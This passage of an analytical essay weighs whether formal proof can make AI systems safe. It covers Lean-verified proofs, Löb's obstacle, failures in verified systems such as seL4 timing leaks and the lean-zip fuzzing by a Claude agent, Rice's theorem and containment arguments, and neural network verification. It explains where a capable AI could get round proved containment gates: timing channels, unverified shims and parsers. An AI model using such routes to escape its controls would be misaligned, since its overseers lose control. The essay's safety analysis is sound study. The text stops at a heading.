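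He put the files in a sandbox, in case the code did something harmful, and tried to compile them, but his machine ran out of memory. He writes on Xena that he told Anthropic he couldn't make any claims about the work until he had seen it compile, so the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and it compiled there. He also checked for cheating by having an AI agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent flagged about 100 lines (The Next Web, *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*), few enough for a person to read.

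Fermat's Last Theorem was a fairly low-risk test, because mathematicians had accepted Andrew Wiles's proof decades earlier. If Lean had wrongly accepted Claude's version, the theorem would still have been true. The Riemann hypothesis had no earlier proof. It concerns the zeta function, ζ(s), which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis says that wherever else it is zero, the real part of s is exactly 1/2.

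On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean across 175,187 files. Someone who read one line a second without sleeping would need more than six months to finish it. Lean's community certified the proof as correct the next day.

The certification, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), follows four tests that Buzzard had proposed a week earlier:

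- The statement is right. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it, and takes only a couple of lines.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people had compiled it and got the same result.
- The code proves that statement and not some other one. Two independent tools compared the theorem that Alpöge proved with the one in Mathlib.
- The proof is valid. Several kernels in different programming languages accepted it, including con-leche and its Rust translation.

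In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland records that his own checks took 28 minutes with nanoda and just over three with con-leche. The older copies of con-leche and its translation that came with Lean gave no verdict, because they couldn't handle a kind of inductive type used in the proof. That's the right way for a checker to fail, since declining a good proof only wastes people's time.

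Some caution about Alpöge's files was warranted, because Sutherland and others compiled them with Lean 4.33.1. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) had revealed a bug in that version that made a nonsensical proof appear with reassuring check marks. The bug was outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up text. It couldn't have made nanoda accept a false proof, because nanoda is a separate program in another language, and Sutherland built con-leche with a later version of Lean. The community also ran its kernels on an inert copy of the proof, so any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

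People who believed the proof on 21 November therefore had good reasons, even though hardly any of them could explain how it worked. For the proof to be wrong, several separately written kernels would all have had to accept the same mistake, including one with a proof that it doesn't make such mistakes. The traditional process has a worse record with this problem. In 1945, Hans Rademacher thought he had disproved the Riemann hypothesis, and *Time* magazine reported it before his argument turned out to be wrong.

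The later history doesn't fit De Millo and Lipton's picture of a dead artifact very well either. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six kernels accepted the short version. Michael Rubinstein had also begun a guide for human readers, whose second draft was 265 pages long and still depended on thirteen statements that it didn't fully prove. People are now paraphrasing the proof and trying to understand it, as De Millo and colleagues said they should, but they already had good reason to believe it when they began.

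Some mathematicians think this gets things backwards. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) said that no mathematician could confirm the proof "with full certainty" and that nobody could claim to understand it. De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* argues that a proof ought to give people reasons that don't depend on anyone's testimony. In principle, a reader can check an ordinary proof alone. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified, but in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he describes this as basically an appeal to authority.

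The association is right about full certainty, but that standard would also rule out most of the mathematics people wrote by hand. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out that no researcher can check every result they use, so mathematicians generally rely on authors they know and journals they trust. A formal proof can reduce this dependence. Anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk space can download Sutherland's files and repeat the check instead of taking Anthropic's word that the Riemann hypothesis is true, though they won't learn why it is true.

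When a proof is too long to read, people observe that certain programs, on certain machines, printed a certain verdict, and they infer that a valid proof exists. This is ordinary evidence about computers, much like the result of an experiment. That is a problem for Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that only mathematical proof gives absolutely trustable information, because they wanted proof to replace this kind of evidence. If ordinary evidence can never justify complete confidence, proofs too long to read can't either.

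Tegmark and Omohundro could reply that the ordinary evidence is now about a kernel, which is much easier to study than an AI system. An AI system may be enormous, and developers replace it every few months. A kernel is small, changes slowly and does the same job for everyone, so thousands of people can look for its faults. That is a good reason to prefer a proved system to an unproved one. But with this reply they would give up the idea that proof is the only evidence that counts, and claim only that some evidence is much better than other evidence.

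### What a system can't prove about itself

The theorem about con-leche assumes that a certain form of set theory is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. Breitner couldn't have removed every assumption of this kind by working harder.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that a consistent system of axioms and rules can't prove its own consistency if it is strong enough for basic arithmetic and a computer can check its proofs. Con-leche checks proofs in Lean's logic. If somebody used Lean to prove, with no extra assumptions, that con-leche never accepts a proof of a contradiction, Lean would in effect have proved its own logic consistent. By Gödel's theorem, that could only happen if the logic were *inconsistent*.

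A system's proof of its own consistency would be little reason to trust it, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency. People believe that set theory is consistent for reasons other than formal proof. Mathematicians have used it for about a century without finding a contradiction, and they have some idea of what its axioms describe.

A related theorem causes more trouble for machines that reason about machines. Write □P for "T proves P". It would be convenient if T could prove

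□P → P

for every statement P, because T could then vouch for its own proofs in general. Löb's theorem says that T proves this only when it already proves P.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves □P → P, and add "P is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves that T doesn't prove P, since otherwise P would be true. But if T doesn't prove P, then adding "P is false" can't cause a contradiction. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent. So "P is false" contradicts T, which means T proves P.

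Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for AI in a 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They considered an agent that takes an action only after proving it acceptable, and that is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. They call such agents "tiling" because each one reproduces the pattern of the last, like tiles on a floor.

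Suppose an AI controls the infusion pump and approves a dose only if T proves that the dose is safe. Before handing over to a faster AI that uses the same T and the same rule, it has to prove that every dose the new AI approves will be safe. By that rule, if the new AI approves a dose, T proves that the dose is safe. To conclude that the dose *is* safe, the first AI needs □P → P, where P is "this dose is safe". By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for doses that it can already prove safe.

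T can easily prove that a dose of 400 units is unsafe. The old AI tries to prove that the new one will never approve this dose. If it knows only the new AI's rule, it has to prove that T will never prove that 400 units is safe. But since T proves the opposite, this amounts to proving that T is consistent, which the old AI can't do. So it can't approve the new AI, even though the two are equally trustworthy. The old AI has the same problem with itself, because the version of it running tomorrow is also a successor that uses T.

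The old AI could check every possible dose beforehand, but that would defeat the purpose of having a faster successor. It could also use a stronger system, T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true, to approve a successor that uses plain T. But that successor could only approve one that used a system weaker than T, so the system would have to get weaker with each generation.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, including an endless sequence of systems, each trusting the next, but they thought these only partly dealt with the underlying puzzle. Another approach is to give up certainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, including ones not yet proved. Roughly speaking, a reasoner that uses it comes to trust its own future probabilities. It also becomes confident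 that its axioms won't produce a contradiction in any proof up to a given length, and there is a limit to how long a proof anyone could ever write down.

A simpler solution for the pump is a gate like the ones provable contracts use. If every dose has to pass through min(requested, 10), the old AI doesn't need to prove anything about how the new one reasons. Hardware that checks proofs as they arrive doesn't have to prove that its own logic is consistent either.

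The people who build the hardware have to believe that the logic is consistent, and a proof in the same logic can't justify that belief. A proof in a stronger logic would raise the same question about the stronger one. Anyone who refused to trust any reasoning without a proof that it was sound could never start, because the proof would also depend on reasoning.

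## How have systems that were proved correct fared in use?

Every formal guarantee about a real machine depends on unproved assumptions. One way to judge the sufficiency claim is to look at how often those assumptions have failed. Engineers have used systems that were proved correct for years, and others have tried hard to break some of them.

### A compiler and a million strange programs

If the infusion pump's compiler mistranslates its program, the pump might deliver 400 units even though its source code sets the dose to min(requested, 10). CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language, has a formal proof that its translation preserves the program's meaning.

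Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program prints a number that depends on everything it has calculated. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the numbers. If one number differed from the rest, the compiler that produced it was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

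CompCert, a compiler that was proved correct, still had bugs. One version miscompiled a comparison between −1 and a number that is always 0 or 1, so that −1 came out as the larger. This bug and five like it were in the front end, the first stage of compilation, which the proof did not cover. Two more bugs came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. These did less harm because the program that processed CompCert's output rejected the invalid instructions.

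Yang and colleagues also found bugs in the other compilers' middle ends, which rearrange a program to make it faster, but found none in CompCert's. This is impressive because they had designed Csmith mainly to test middle ends. Partly because of their reports, CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, Csmith could not find a case where the version under development produced wrong code. Csmith's programs did not use fractions, text strings or recursion, so the tests were no evidence about how CompCert handles those.

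### seL4 and the leak through the clock

The proofs about the seL4 microkernel go further. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes proofs that the kernel's C code does what an abstract specification requires and that the machine code matches the C. Other proofs in the paper show that the kernel enforces its rules about which program may change which data, and that engineers can configure it to stop programs from passing each other information through memory.

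Proving the kernel's C code correct uncovered 144 defects, in addition to the 16 already found through student projects and an effort to move the kernel to another processor. Most were simple mistakes. For example, the interrupt controller returns 255 to signal that there is no interrupt, but one line of code checked for zero instead. Both counts are for the same code by the same team, so the programmers' skill can't explain the difference. But the earlier use was not thorough testing, and better testing would have found more than 16.

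Klein and colleagues also reported that one common kind of change no longer happened after verification: fixing bugs in the implementation.

The most serious trouble came from the hardware, which the proofs assume behaves as described. Suppose seL4 runs two programs on a hospital computer, one with access to patient records and one with access to the internet, and keeps their memory separate. The programs still share a cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. The first program can send a 1 by pushing the second program's data out of the cache, or a 0 by leaving it there. The second program times its own reads to receive the records one bit at a time, although neither program touches the other's memory. *Time Protection* (2018) describes the separation of memory as a solved problem, citing seL4's proofs, but treats leaks through timing as unsolved.

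In 2018, the Meltdown and Spectre attacks showed how bad such leaks could be. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. If a guess is wrong, the processor throws away the results, but traces remain in the cache, and both attacks used timing to read secrets from them. In Trustworthy Systems' *Crisis* (2018), seL4's developers acknowledged that Meltdown affected the kernel and that one program running on seL4 could use Spectre to attack another. They patched the kernel against Meltdown, which made it slower.

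Meltdown mainly affected Intel processors, and the Intel version of seL4 had no proof in 2014. The developers were also adding defences against Spectre for two families of ARM processor that the 2014 proofs covered.

No theorem about seL4 was false, because none of them covered timing. But a hospital that had heard "seL4 provably stops programs from leaking information to each other" would have believed something false. This is a clear case against the sufficiency claim if "suitable" properties include those proved for seL4, which were about as strong as any that had been proved for a general-purpose kernel.

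Eight years later, researchers at UNSW Sydney were still working on a proof that seL4 prevents timing leaks. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, explains that the kernel needs the hardware's help to prevent these leaks. Whenever the kernel switches between programs, it has to clear the shared state, then wait until a fixed time so that the time spent clearing it reveals nothing. Earlier work found that Intel and ARM processors had no instruction for clearing some of that state, so no operating system could close every leak on them. An experimental processor that the group developed with ETH Zürich has the necessary instructions.

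Sison also describes a gap between seL4's abstract specification and its reference manual, which programmers read to learn what the kernel does. Nobody has proved that the two agree. The group had nearly finished such proofs for a few of the kernel's operations.

### Sixteen bugs in three proved systems

A company that must not lose data keeps copies on several computers, which have to agree on the order of changes even when some of them crash. Programs that do this are notoriously hard to write correctly. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) read and tested the code of three that came with formal proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs.

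Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and disk. Verdi's shim could only handle user requests that arrived in one piece. Networks often deliver a message in several pieces, and when that happened the server crashed. Another bug let a user hide a second command inside the name of the item they requested. Chapar's proof assumed a network that never loses or repeats a message, but its shim sent messages by a method that can do both.

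Three bugs were in the verification tools. Two of them could make IronFleet's tools pass an incorrect program, much as soundness bugs in proof checkers can.

The other two were in specifications or in the tests meant to check them. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. If a hospital sent orders to its pumps through such a system, the network could duplicate a message and a patient could get a second dose, even though every theorem proved about the system would still be true.

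In more than eight months of searching, Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for mistakes in the rules by which the computers reach agreement and found none. Mature systems without proofs have many such mistakes. So the proofs worked for the part programmers find hardest, but some ordinary mistakes survived in a few hundred lines of code around it.

The study examined only three research prototypes and deliberately left out faults in the operating system and the hardware, so it can't show that such faults are rare. It does suggest testing these boundaries, and the tools the team built to do so detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

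### The Wi-Fi handshake

In the cases so far, most faults were in code that nobody had claimed to verify. The 2017 attack on WPA2, the standard that protected nearly all modern Wi-Fi networks, exposed a fault in the design itself.

When a phone joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a secret key. This is the handshake. The phone then encrypts each packet of data using the key and a counter, which goes up by one each time. Together they produce a stream of random-looking bits, k, and the phone combines k with the message p to get the encrypted packet:

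c = p ⊕ k

Here ⊕ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. If the phone ever uses the same key with the same counter value for two packets, k is the same for both and cancels out:

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂

An eavesdropper who knows or can guess one of the messages can then work out the other.

The phone installs the key when it receives the third message. If its reply gets lost, the router sends the third message again. The phone then installs the same key a second time and resets the counter. An attacker within range can force this by blocking the reply, but background noise can also cause it.

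Researchers had proved that the handshake keeps the key secret, and separately that the encryption method is secure. Vanhoef (2017) pointed out in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that nobody had proved the combination secure. The encryption was safe only if the counter never repeated under the same key, and the handshake proof did not cover when a device installs the key. Both theorems are still true, and the attack never reveals the key.

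Because the fault was in the standard, a device that followed the standard correctly was probably vulnerable. Apart from password guessing, nobody had published an attack on the handshake in over a decade, so experience had given no warning either. Researchers have since built a formal model that includes key installation and reproduces the attacks, and have used it to prove that certain patches stop them. A better specification can make such proofs possible, but somebody first had to notice what was missing, which Vanhoef did while rereading some code to put off finishing another paper.

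### Lean-zip under attack

Human experts wrote the proofs in all these cases. In a more recent test, AI wrote both the program and the proof, and another AI then attacked the result.

Zlib is a widely used data compression library. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving rewrote zlib in Lean, got the new version through the test suite, and then proved it correct. One of the main theorems about the new version, called lean-zip, is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte gives back exactly the original data.

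This theorem would also be true of a program that returned the data unchanged, so it doesn't prove on its own that lean-zip makes files smaller. It also covers only files that lean-zip compressed, not files from strangers, which could contain anything and might be malicious.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip in April 2026. Before the attack, the tester removed all the theorems, specifications and documentation, so that the attacking AI, a Claude agent, would not give up early on learning that the code was verified. The tester also removed the links to the original C version of zlib, leaving only lean-zip's own code.

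The main method was fuzzing, feeding a program huge numbers of altered or malformed inputs to see whether it misbehaves. Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, and they ran the program 105,823,818 times in total, covering compression, decompression and the unpacking of several kinds of archive. Claude also wrote 48 attack files by hand, modelled on known weaknesses in zlib.

They found no memory faults in the verified code, but found two bugs elsewhere. Claude, still unaware of the proofs, judged the verified code one of the most memory-safe codebases it had analysed.

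One was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software, written in C++, that every compiled Lean program needs. When a program asks for space to hold n bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. The sum is a 64-bit number, so it wraps round to zero at 2⁶⁴, like a car's odometer. If n is the largest 64-bit number, the sum is

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23

which wraps round to 23. The runtime sets aside 23 bytes, and the program then tries to read an enormous amount of data into them. The excess overwrites whatever is next to them in memory, which attackers can sometimes use to take over a program. The bug was in every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and an archive of only 156 bytes could trigger it.

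The other bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which nobody had proved any theorems about. The parser reads the labels on a ZIP file before unpacking it. If the label on a 156-byte file gave the size of its contents as several billion gigabytes, the parser tried to allocate that much memory and crashed. The standard unzip program first checks the label against the actual size of the file.

The two bugs are connected because the parser passed the false size to the runtime without checking it. The check that unzip makes would also have stopped the malicious archive from reaching the runtime's bug. A proof about the parser might have required adding that check, but other Lean programs would still have had the faulty runtime.

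The clean result for the verified code is good evidence about memory faults, but weaker evidence about the theorem. The tools mainly checked for crashes and misuse of memory, and Lean's design prevents many such errors in any program, even one with no proof that its compression works. The tools could have missed a fault that quietly produced the wrong output, so people would have to rely on the theorem to rule out faults of that kind.

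### Why the faults are where they are

In all these cases, the failures were outside what people had proved. That is partly true by definition, since a proved property can fail only if the checker or the description is wrong. But a bad enough checker or description could have left faults in the verified code, and extensive testing with Csmith and the lean-zip fuzzers found none there.

People can disagree about which code counts as verified. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries that their maker advertised as formally verified. Nine were in unverified code, including one that made Signal, the messaging app, fail to decrypt real messages. The maker replied that nobody had found a bug in the *verified* code. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, disputed this in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026). Whether the bug was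 in verified code made little difference to someone whose messages wouldn't decrypt. To decide whether to trust a library, a buyer needs a list of what the proofs leave out, which the word "verified" doesn't provide.

*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), the reply from the maker, Cryspen, also reports that HACL*, an older verified library, has had "several bugs" in nine years. The library contains about 135,000 lines of generated code for most modern cryptographic methods. That seems a good record for so much code, but it is hard to say how good without a similar unverified library for comparison.

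Comparisons between verified and unverified software can overstate the benefit of proof. People who verify software tend to choose small programs, design them to be simple, and employ unusually careful engineers, so these programs would have fewer bugs than average even without a proof. seL4, for example, has only about 10,000 lines of code, and its developers designed it to make the proof manageable.

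Selection can't explain everything, though. CompCert had wrong-code bugs in its front end and none in its verified middle end, although both were part of the same carefully built compiler. Careful engineering is also a hard way to explain the 144 extra defects in seL4, which the careful engineers had introduced themselves, or lean-zip, which no human expert wrote line by line.

Selection may also make proved systems look less reliable than they are. A bug in a "proved" system attracts more attention than a bug in an ordinary one, so researchers have a reason to look for one. Nobody has a full count of proved systems and their failures, so we can learn from the record what kinds of fault survive a proof, but not how often proved systems fail.

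### What proof costs

The record is short mainly because proof has been expensive. Klein and colleagues report that designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving the code correct took another 20.5, including about nine spent on general tools. Kernel and proof together cost $362 per line of code. They estimated that a team using the same methods and tools could build and verify a new kernel in eight person-years, at $127 per line. That would be about twice the cost of ordinary software, but much less than the industry's rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for code certified to a high security standard without such a proof.

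Changes also take a lot of work to verify. One small, local improvement took a day to write and two or three days to verify. A new way for programs to reply to messages changed less than 5% of the code, but it broke assumptions throughout the proof, and repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

AI has changed these figures quickly. In early 2026, Anthropic used a team of AI agents to write a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for less than $20,000, or under 20 cents a line. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* noted in February that nobody was verifying the result, and judged that AI could not yet prove such a compiler correct. The next month, 10 AI agents built a small programming language over a weekend and proved 52 theorems about it, including the correctness of five compiler optimisations. *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura,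 2026) reports that the project came to about 7,400 lines of Lean, none of them written by de Moura, who ran it. By August, Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem.

*Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a system that studies an existing program, decides what to specify, and proves theorems about it, all with almost no human work. On three real codebases it produced more than 1,200 theorems and found genuine bugs in a drone's autopilot. The bugs show that some of its specifications were worth having. The number of theorems is much weaker evidence of this, because AI-written programs can pass verification with specifications that require almost nothing.

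If proofs take little time and money to produce, engineers should be able to verify parts that used to be too tedious or expensive, such as archive parsers and shims. That would remove many of the faults in this record. It would not have revealed that seL4's model left out time, or that the WPA2 proofs left out key installation, unless a person or an AI had thought to ask about them.

### From compilers to AI

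The record is most relevant to the simple gates that Tegmark and Omohundro want to put between an AI and the world. A chip that runs only signed programs has a short specification, like the systems described here, and experts can examine it for years. The records of CompCert and seL4 give good reason to expect that proving such a chip correct would remove most of the mistakes in its logic.

The record is less encouraging about how well the chip would withstand attack. Tegmark and Omohundro assume that a capable attacker will find the holes in a system. Such an attacker would skip the proved part and try the processor's timing, the code that reads incoming messages, and the handling of messages that arrive twice. An AI agent that was not a superintelligence needed only a weekend to find a hole in the runtime beneath lean-zip. Their premise therefore implies that a proof about the gate is not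 sufficient without strong evidence for everything the proof assumes.

Supporters of provable safety could reply that engineers can keep extending a proof, as CompCert's developer did with the front end and seL4's developers did with the compiler, and that AI will make proofs easier to produce. But CompCert and seL4 improved partly because outsiders found faults and the developers had time to fix them. The designers of a gate meant to contain a dangerous AI may not get the chance to fix a fault after the AI finds it, so they would have to find the bad assumptions first.

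The record provides much less evidence about the AI behind the gate. Programmers, human or AI, wrote every system described here as explicit code and could state fairly precisely what it should do. A neural network learns its behaviour from data, and whether anyone can prove comparable properties of one is a separate question.

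## Can the properties that matter be proved of a modern AI system?

Some computer scientists think nobody will ever prove that an advanced AI system is safe, because of Rice's theorem from 1953. Others routinely prove properties of neural networks, and compete each summer to see whose software can prove the most. The two groups don't contradict each other, because the theorem is about every possible program at once, while the competition is about fairly narrow properties of particular networks.

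### No checker for every program

Rice's theorem is about what programs do, not how they are written. For any behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as never delivering more than 10 units, no method can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behaviour.

The proof is short. Suppose someone had a checker that could always tell whether a program will ever deliver more than 10 units. Give it this program:

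```
def pump():
    mystery_program()
    deliver(400)
```

The mystery program can be any program without access to the motor. If it eventually stops, the pump delivers 400 units, but if it runs forever, the pump never reaches the second line and delivers nothing. So anyone with the checker could use it on the pump to find out whether the mystery program stops. Alan Turing had already proved that no method can always tell whether a program stops, so the checker can't exist.

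Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues made the same argument in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), with harm to humans in place of the overdose. The paper drew wide press coverage when a journal published it in 2021. They define containment as stopping a superintelligence from acting when its program would harm people and letting it act otherwise. They assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program. Nobody can decide whether an arbitrary program would harm people, so they conclude that containment is impossible.

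The standard reply is *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, engineers don't need a method that works for every program, only one that works for their particular program, which they can design to be easy to reason about.

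Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued that verifying restricted kinds of program won't help, because a machine meant to deal with epidemics or poverty needs a general programming language and takes the state of the world as its input. CSER answered that designers could build a very capable AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That answer looks weaker now than in 2021, since AI agents write and run their own programs every day. But the requests of a machine that runs arbitrary programs can still pass through a verified gate like min(requested, 10), which never grants more than 10, however unpredictable the machine is.

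Rice's theorem also allows a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", because it only rules out one that is both always right and always able to give a verdict. Hardware that runs only programs with a proof needs a checker that never accepts a harmful program, but the checker can reject some harmless ones.

A checker that accepts only programs it can prove harmless will reject some harmless ones. If a program is harmful, a computer can detect this by simulating it for long enough. If every harmless program had a proof of its harmlessness from some fixed, sound set of axioms, the computer could run the simulation and search for a proof at the same time, and one of them would eventually settle the question. But by Rice's theorem, no procedure can settle it for every program, so some harmless programs have no such proof. This counts against the strictest form of the necessity claim, because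 these programs are safe without being provably safe. However, the known examples are contrived, and people would need some other reason to believe that such a program was safe.

### Systems that stop and systems that change

Rice's theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so in principle someone could check them all.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs meet some standard of what people want. They recommend building AI systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned, so that alignment comes from the design instead of a later inspection. They also want a guarantee that the system reaches a final state in a finite number of steps.

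The advice about design is sensible, and engineers already follow it for verified software. Requiring the system to stop removes the difficulty in Rice's theorem, because the mystery program always finishes, but it doesn't ensure safety. A pump could deliver a harmful dose of 400 units and then switch itself off. Designers would still have to show that the system does nothing harmful before it stops. For that, they need operations that are proved safe both individually and in combination, since two safe doses can add up to an overdose.

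Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that safety can't be verified in general even for finite machines. The argument uses a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, which implies that no procedure can list all the statements that are true of every finite structure. Roughly, this means that no general method can certify a property across all the finite machines that a system might become. The safety of a single fixed finite machine is decidable, but in the worst case the check would take impractically long. Gumbau Mezquita calls this a trilemma, because no verifier can be infallible, complete and fast enough to use for every system all at once.

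The same paper then considers AI that rewrites itself. Even if somebody has verified the current version, no algorithm can decide, for every way a system might modify itself, whether the next version will still be safe. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, this time to the property of staying safe after a modification. Gumbau Mezquita argues that having a second AGI supervise the first doesn't help, because the second would also need a supervisor. The paper concludes that a safety certificate can last only if the system has stopped changing what it does, and that such a system is no longer general.

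That conclusion is too strong. If the pump's software rewrote itself every night, its behavior would keep changing, but the limit set by a fixed gate would remain provable. A designer can also require each new version to come with a proof that a fixed checker accepts. Gumbau Mezquita discusses proof-carrying code of this kind and describes it as a sacrifice of some freedom to change, some speed or some exactness. The sacrifice is large if the gate has to block everything harmful, but engineers make the same sort of sacrifice whenever they fit a safety valve.

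### Accurate, trusted and as good as a human

A more recent result seems to bear directly on trust. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. The result depends on how they define them:

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a false answer. It may say "don't know".
- A group of people *trust* a system if they assume that it is accurate.
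- A system is a *human-level reasoner* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Suppose an AI system called A examines programs and says whether they always stop. In the simplest version of the proof, A always responds, and always gives the same response to the same question. Now consider a program that consults A about itself:

```
def g():
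    if A(g) == "always stops":
        loop_forever()
    else:
        return 0
```

If A answers that g always stops, g runs forever and A is wrong. If A answers that g doesn't always stop, g returns 0 immediately and A is wrong. An accurate A therefore has to output "don't know", in which case g stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can follow this reasoning and conclude that g stops. A can't reach that conclusion, so it isn't a human-level reasoner.

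Improving A doesn't remove the problem. If its developers teach it the answer for g, someone can write a new program that calls the improved A. Setting a time limit doesn't help much either. For any number of steps T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program with a short proof that it won't stop within T steps, but A needs almost T steps to reach that answer. They also extend the result to harmful behaviour. A pump could run A to check whether the pump itself is harmless, deliver 400 units if A outputs yes, and otherwise deliver nothing. An accurate A can't classify this pump as harmless, although people who trust A can see that it is.

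A version of the result also holds for systems that give probabilities. Suppose that whenever A gives a probability that a program stops, it is within 0.25 of the true probability. Then some program provably stops with a probability of at least 99%, but A must decline to say how likely that program is to stop.

None of this shows that humans reason better than machines, and Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim it does. A program could also prompt a particular nurse to predict whether the program will stop, and then do the opposite. The nurse would have to decline to answer, but a colleague who trusted the nurse could work out that the program stops.

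The theorem also doesn't support either side of the argument about proof, because Panigrahy and Sharan count people as trusting a system if they assume it is accurate, whether that assumption comes from proof, testing or both. By "trust" they mean a belief that a system makes no mistakes, which is much narrower than accepting dependence on it. The conflict disappears under looser definitions. Most hospitals would gladly use a system that is right 99.99% of the time, or one that matches people at everything except analysing programs like g, even though the first isn't accurate and the second isn't a human-level reasoner by Panigrahy and Sharan's definitions.

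They suggest that self-reference may become less far-fetched as AI becomes more general. This is plausible, since developers already use AI models to review software that calls AI models. But a careful AI reviewer should occasionally answer "don't know" about such software.

### How to prove something about a neural network

For today's neural networks, the main obstacles to proof are the number of possible inputs and the size of the calculation. Undecidability is less of an obstacle because a network does a fixed series of calculations on each input and then stops. A chatbot does this once for each token (a word or part of a word) until it reaches the end of its reply or a length limit.

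A tiny network shows how verifiers deal with many inputs at once. Many networks consist of neurons that add up their inputs, with weights, and output the total if it is positive or 0 if it isn't. With two such neurons, we can build the pump's dose limit. For a request x, let

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 10)

dose = h₁ − h₂

For any request of 0 or more, this network computes min(requested, 10). A request for 4 gives 4 − 0 = 4, and a request for 400 gives 400 − 390 = 10.

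Suppose a verifier has to prove that the dose never exceeds 10 for any request between 0 and 20. The crudest method tracks the range of each neuron separately. The first neuron, h₁, lies between 0 and 20 and the second, h₂, between 0 and 10, so the dose lies between 0 − 10 = −10 and 20 − 0 = 20. This range is correct but too wide to prove the limit. A dose of 20 would require h₁ to be 20 while h₂ is 0, so the request would have to be both 20 and no more than 10. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that methods like this can make "stupid mistakes" because their approximations are too loose.

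A better verifier remembers that both neurons depend on the same x. Since x isn't negative, h₁ = x. And h₂ is never less than x − 10, whichever side of 10 the request is on. So

dose = x − h₂ ≤ x − (x − 10) = 10

The verifier has replaced a bent function with a straight line that lies on or below it, which makes the algebra easy. In a large network, the errors from these straight lines can add up until the final bound is useless. The verifier then splits the problem into cases according to whether particular neurons are on or off. Here the cases would be requests up to 10 and requests over 10, as in the original two-case proof. But 300 undecided neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. For many problems, a good verifier needs only a tiny fraction of them, but it can't always avoid exponential growth in the number of cases.

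### The state of the competition

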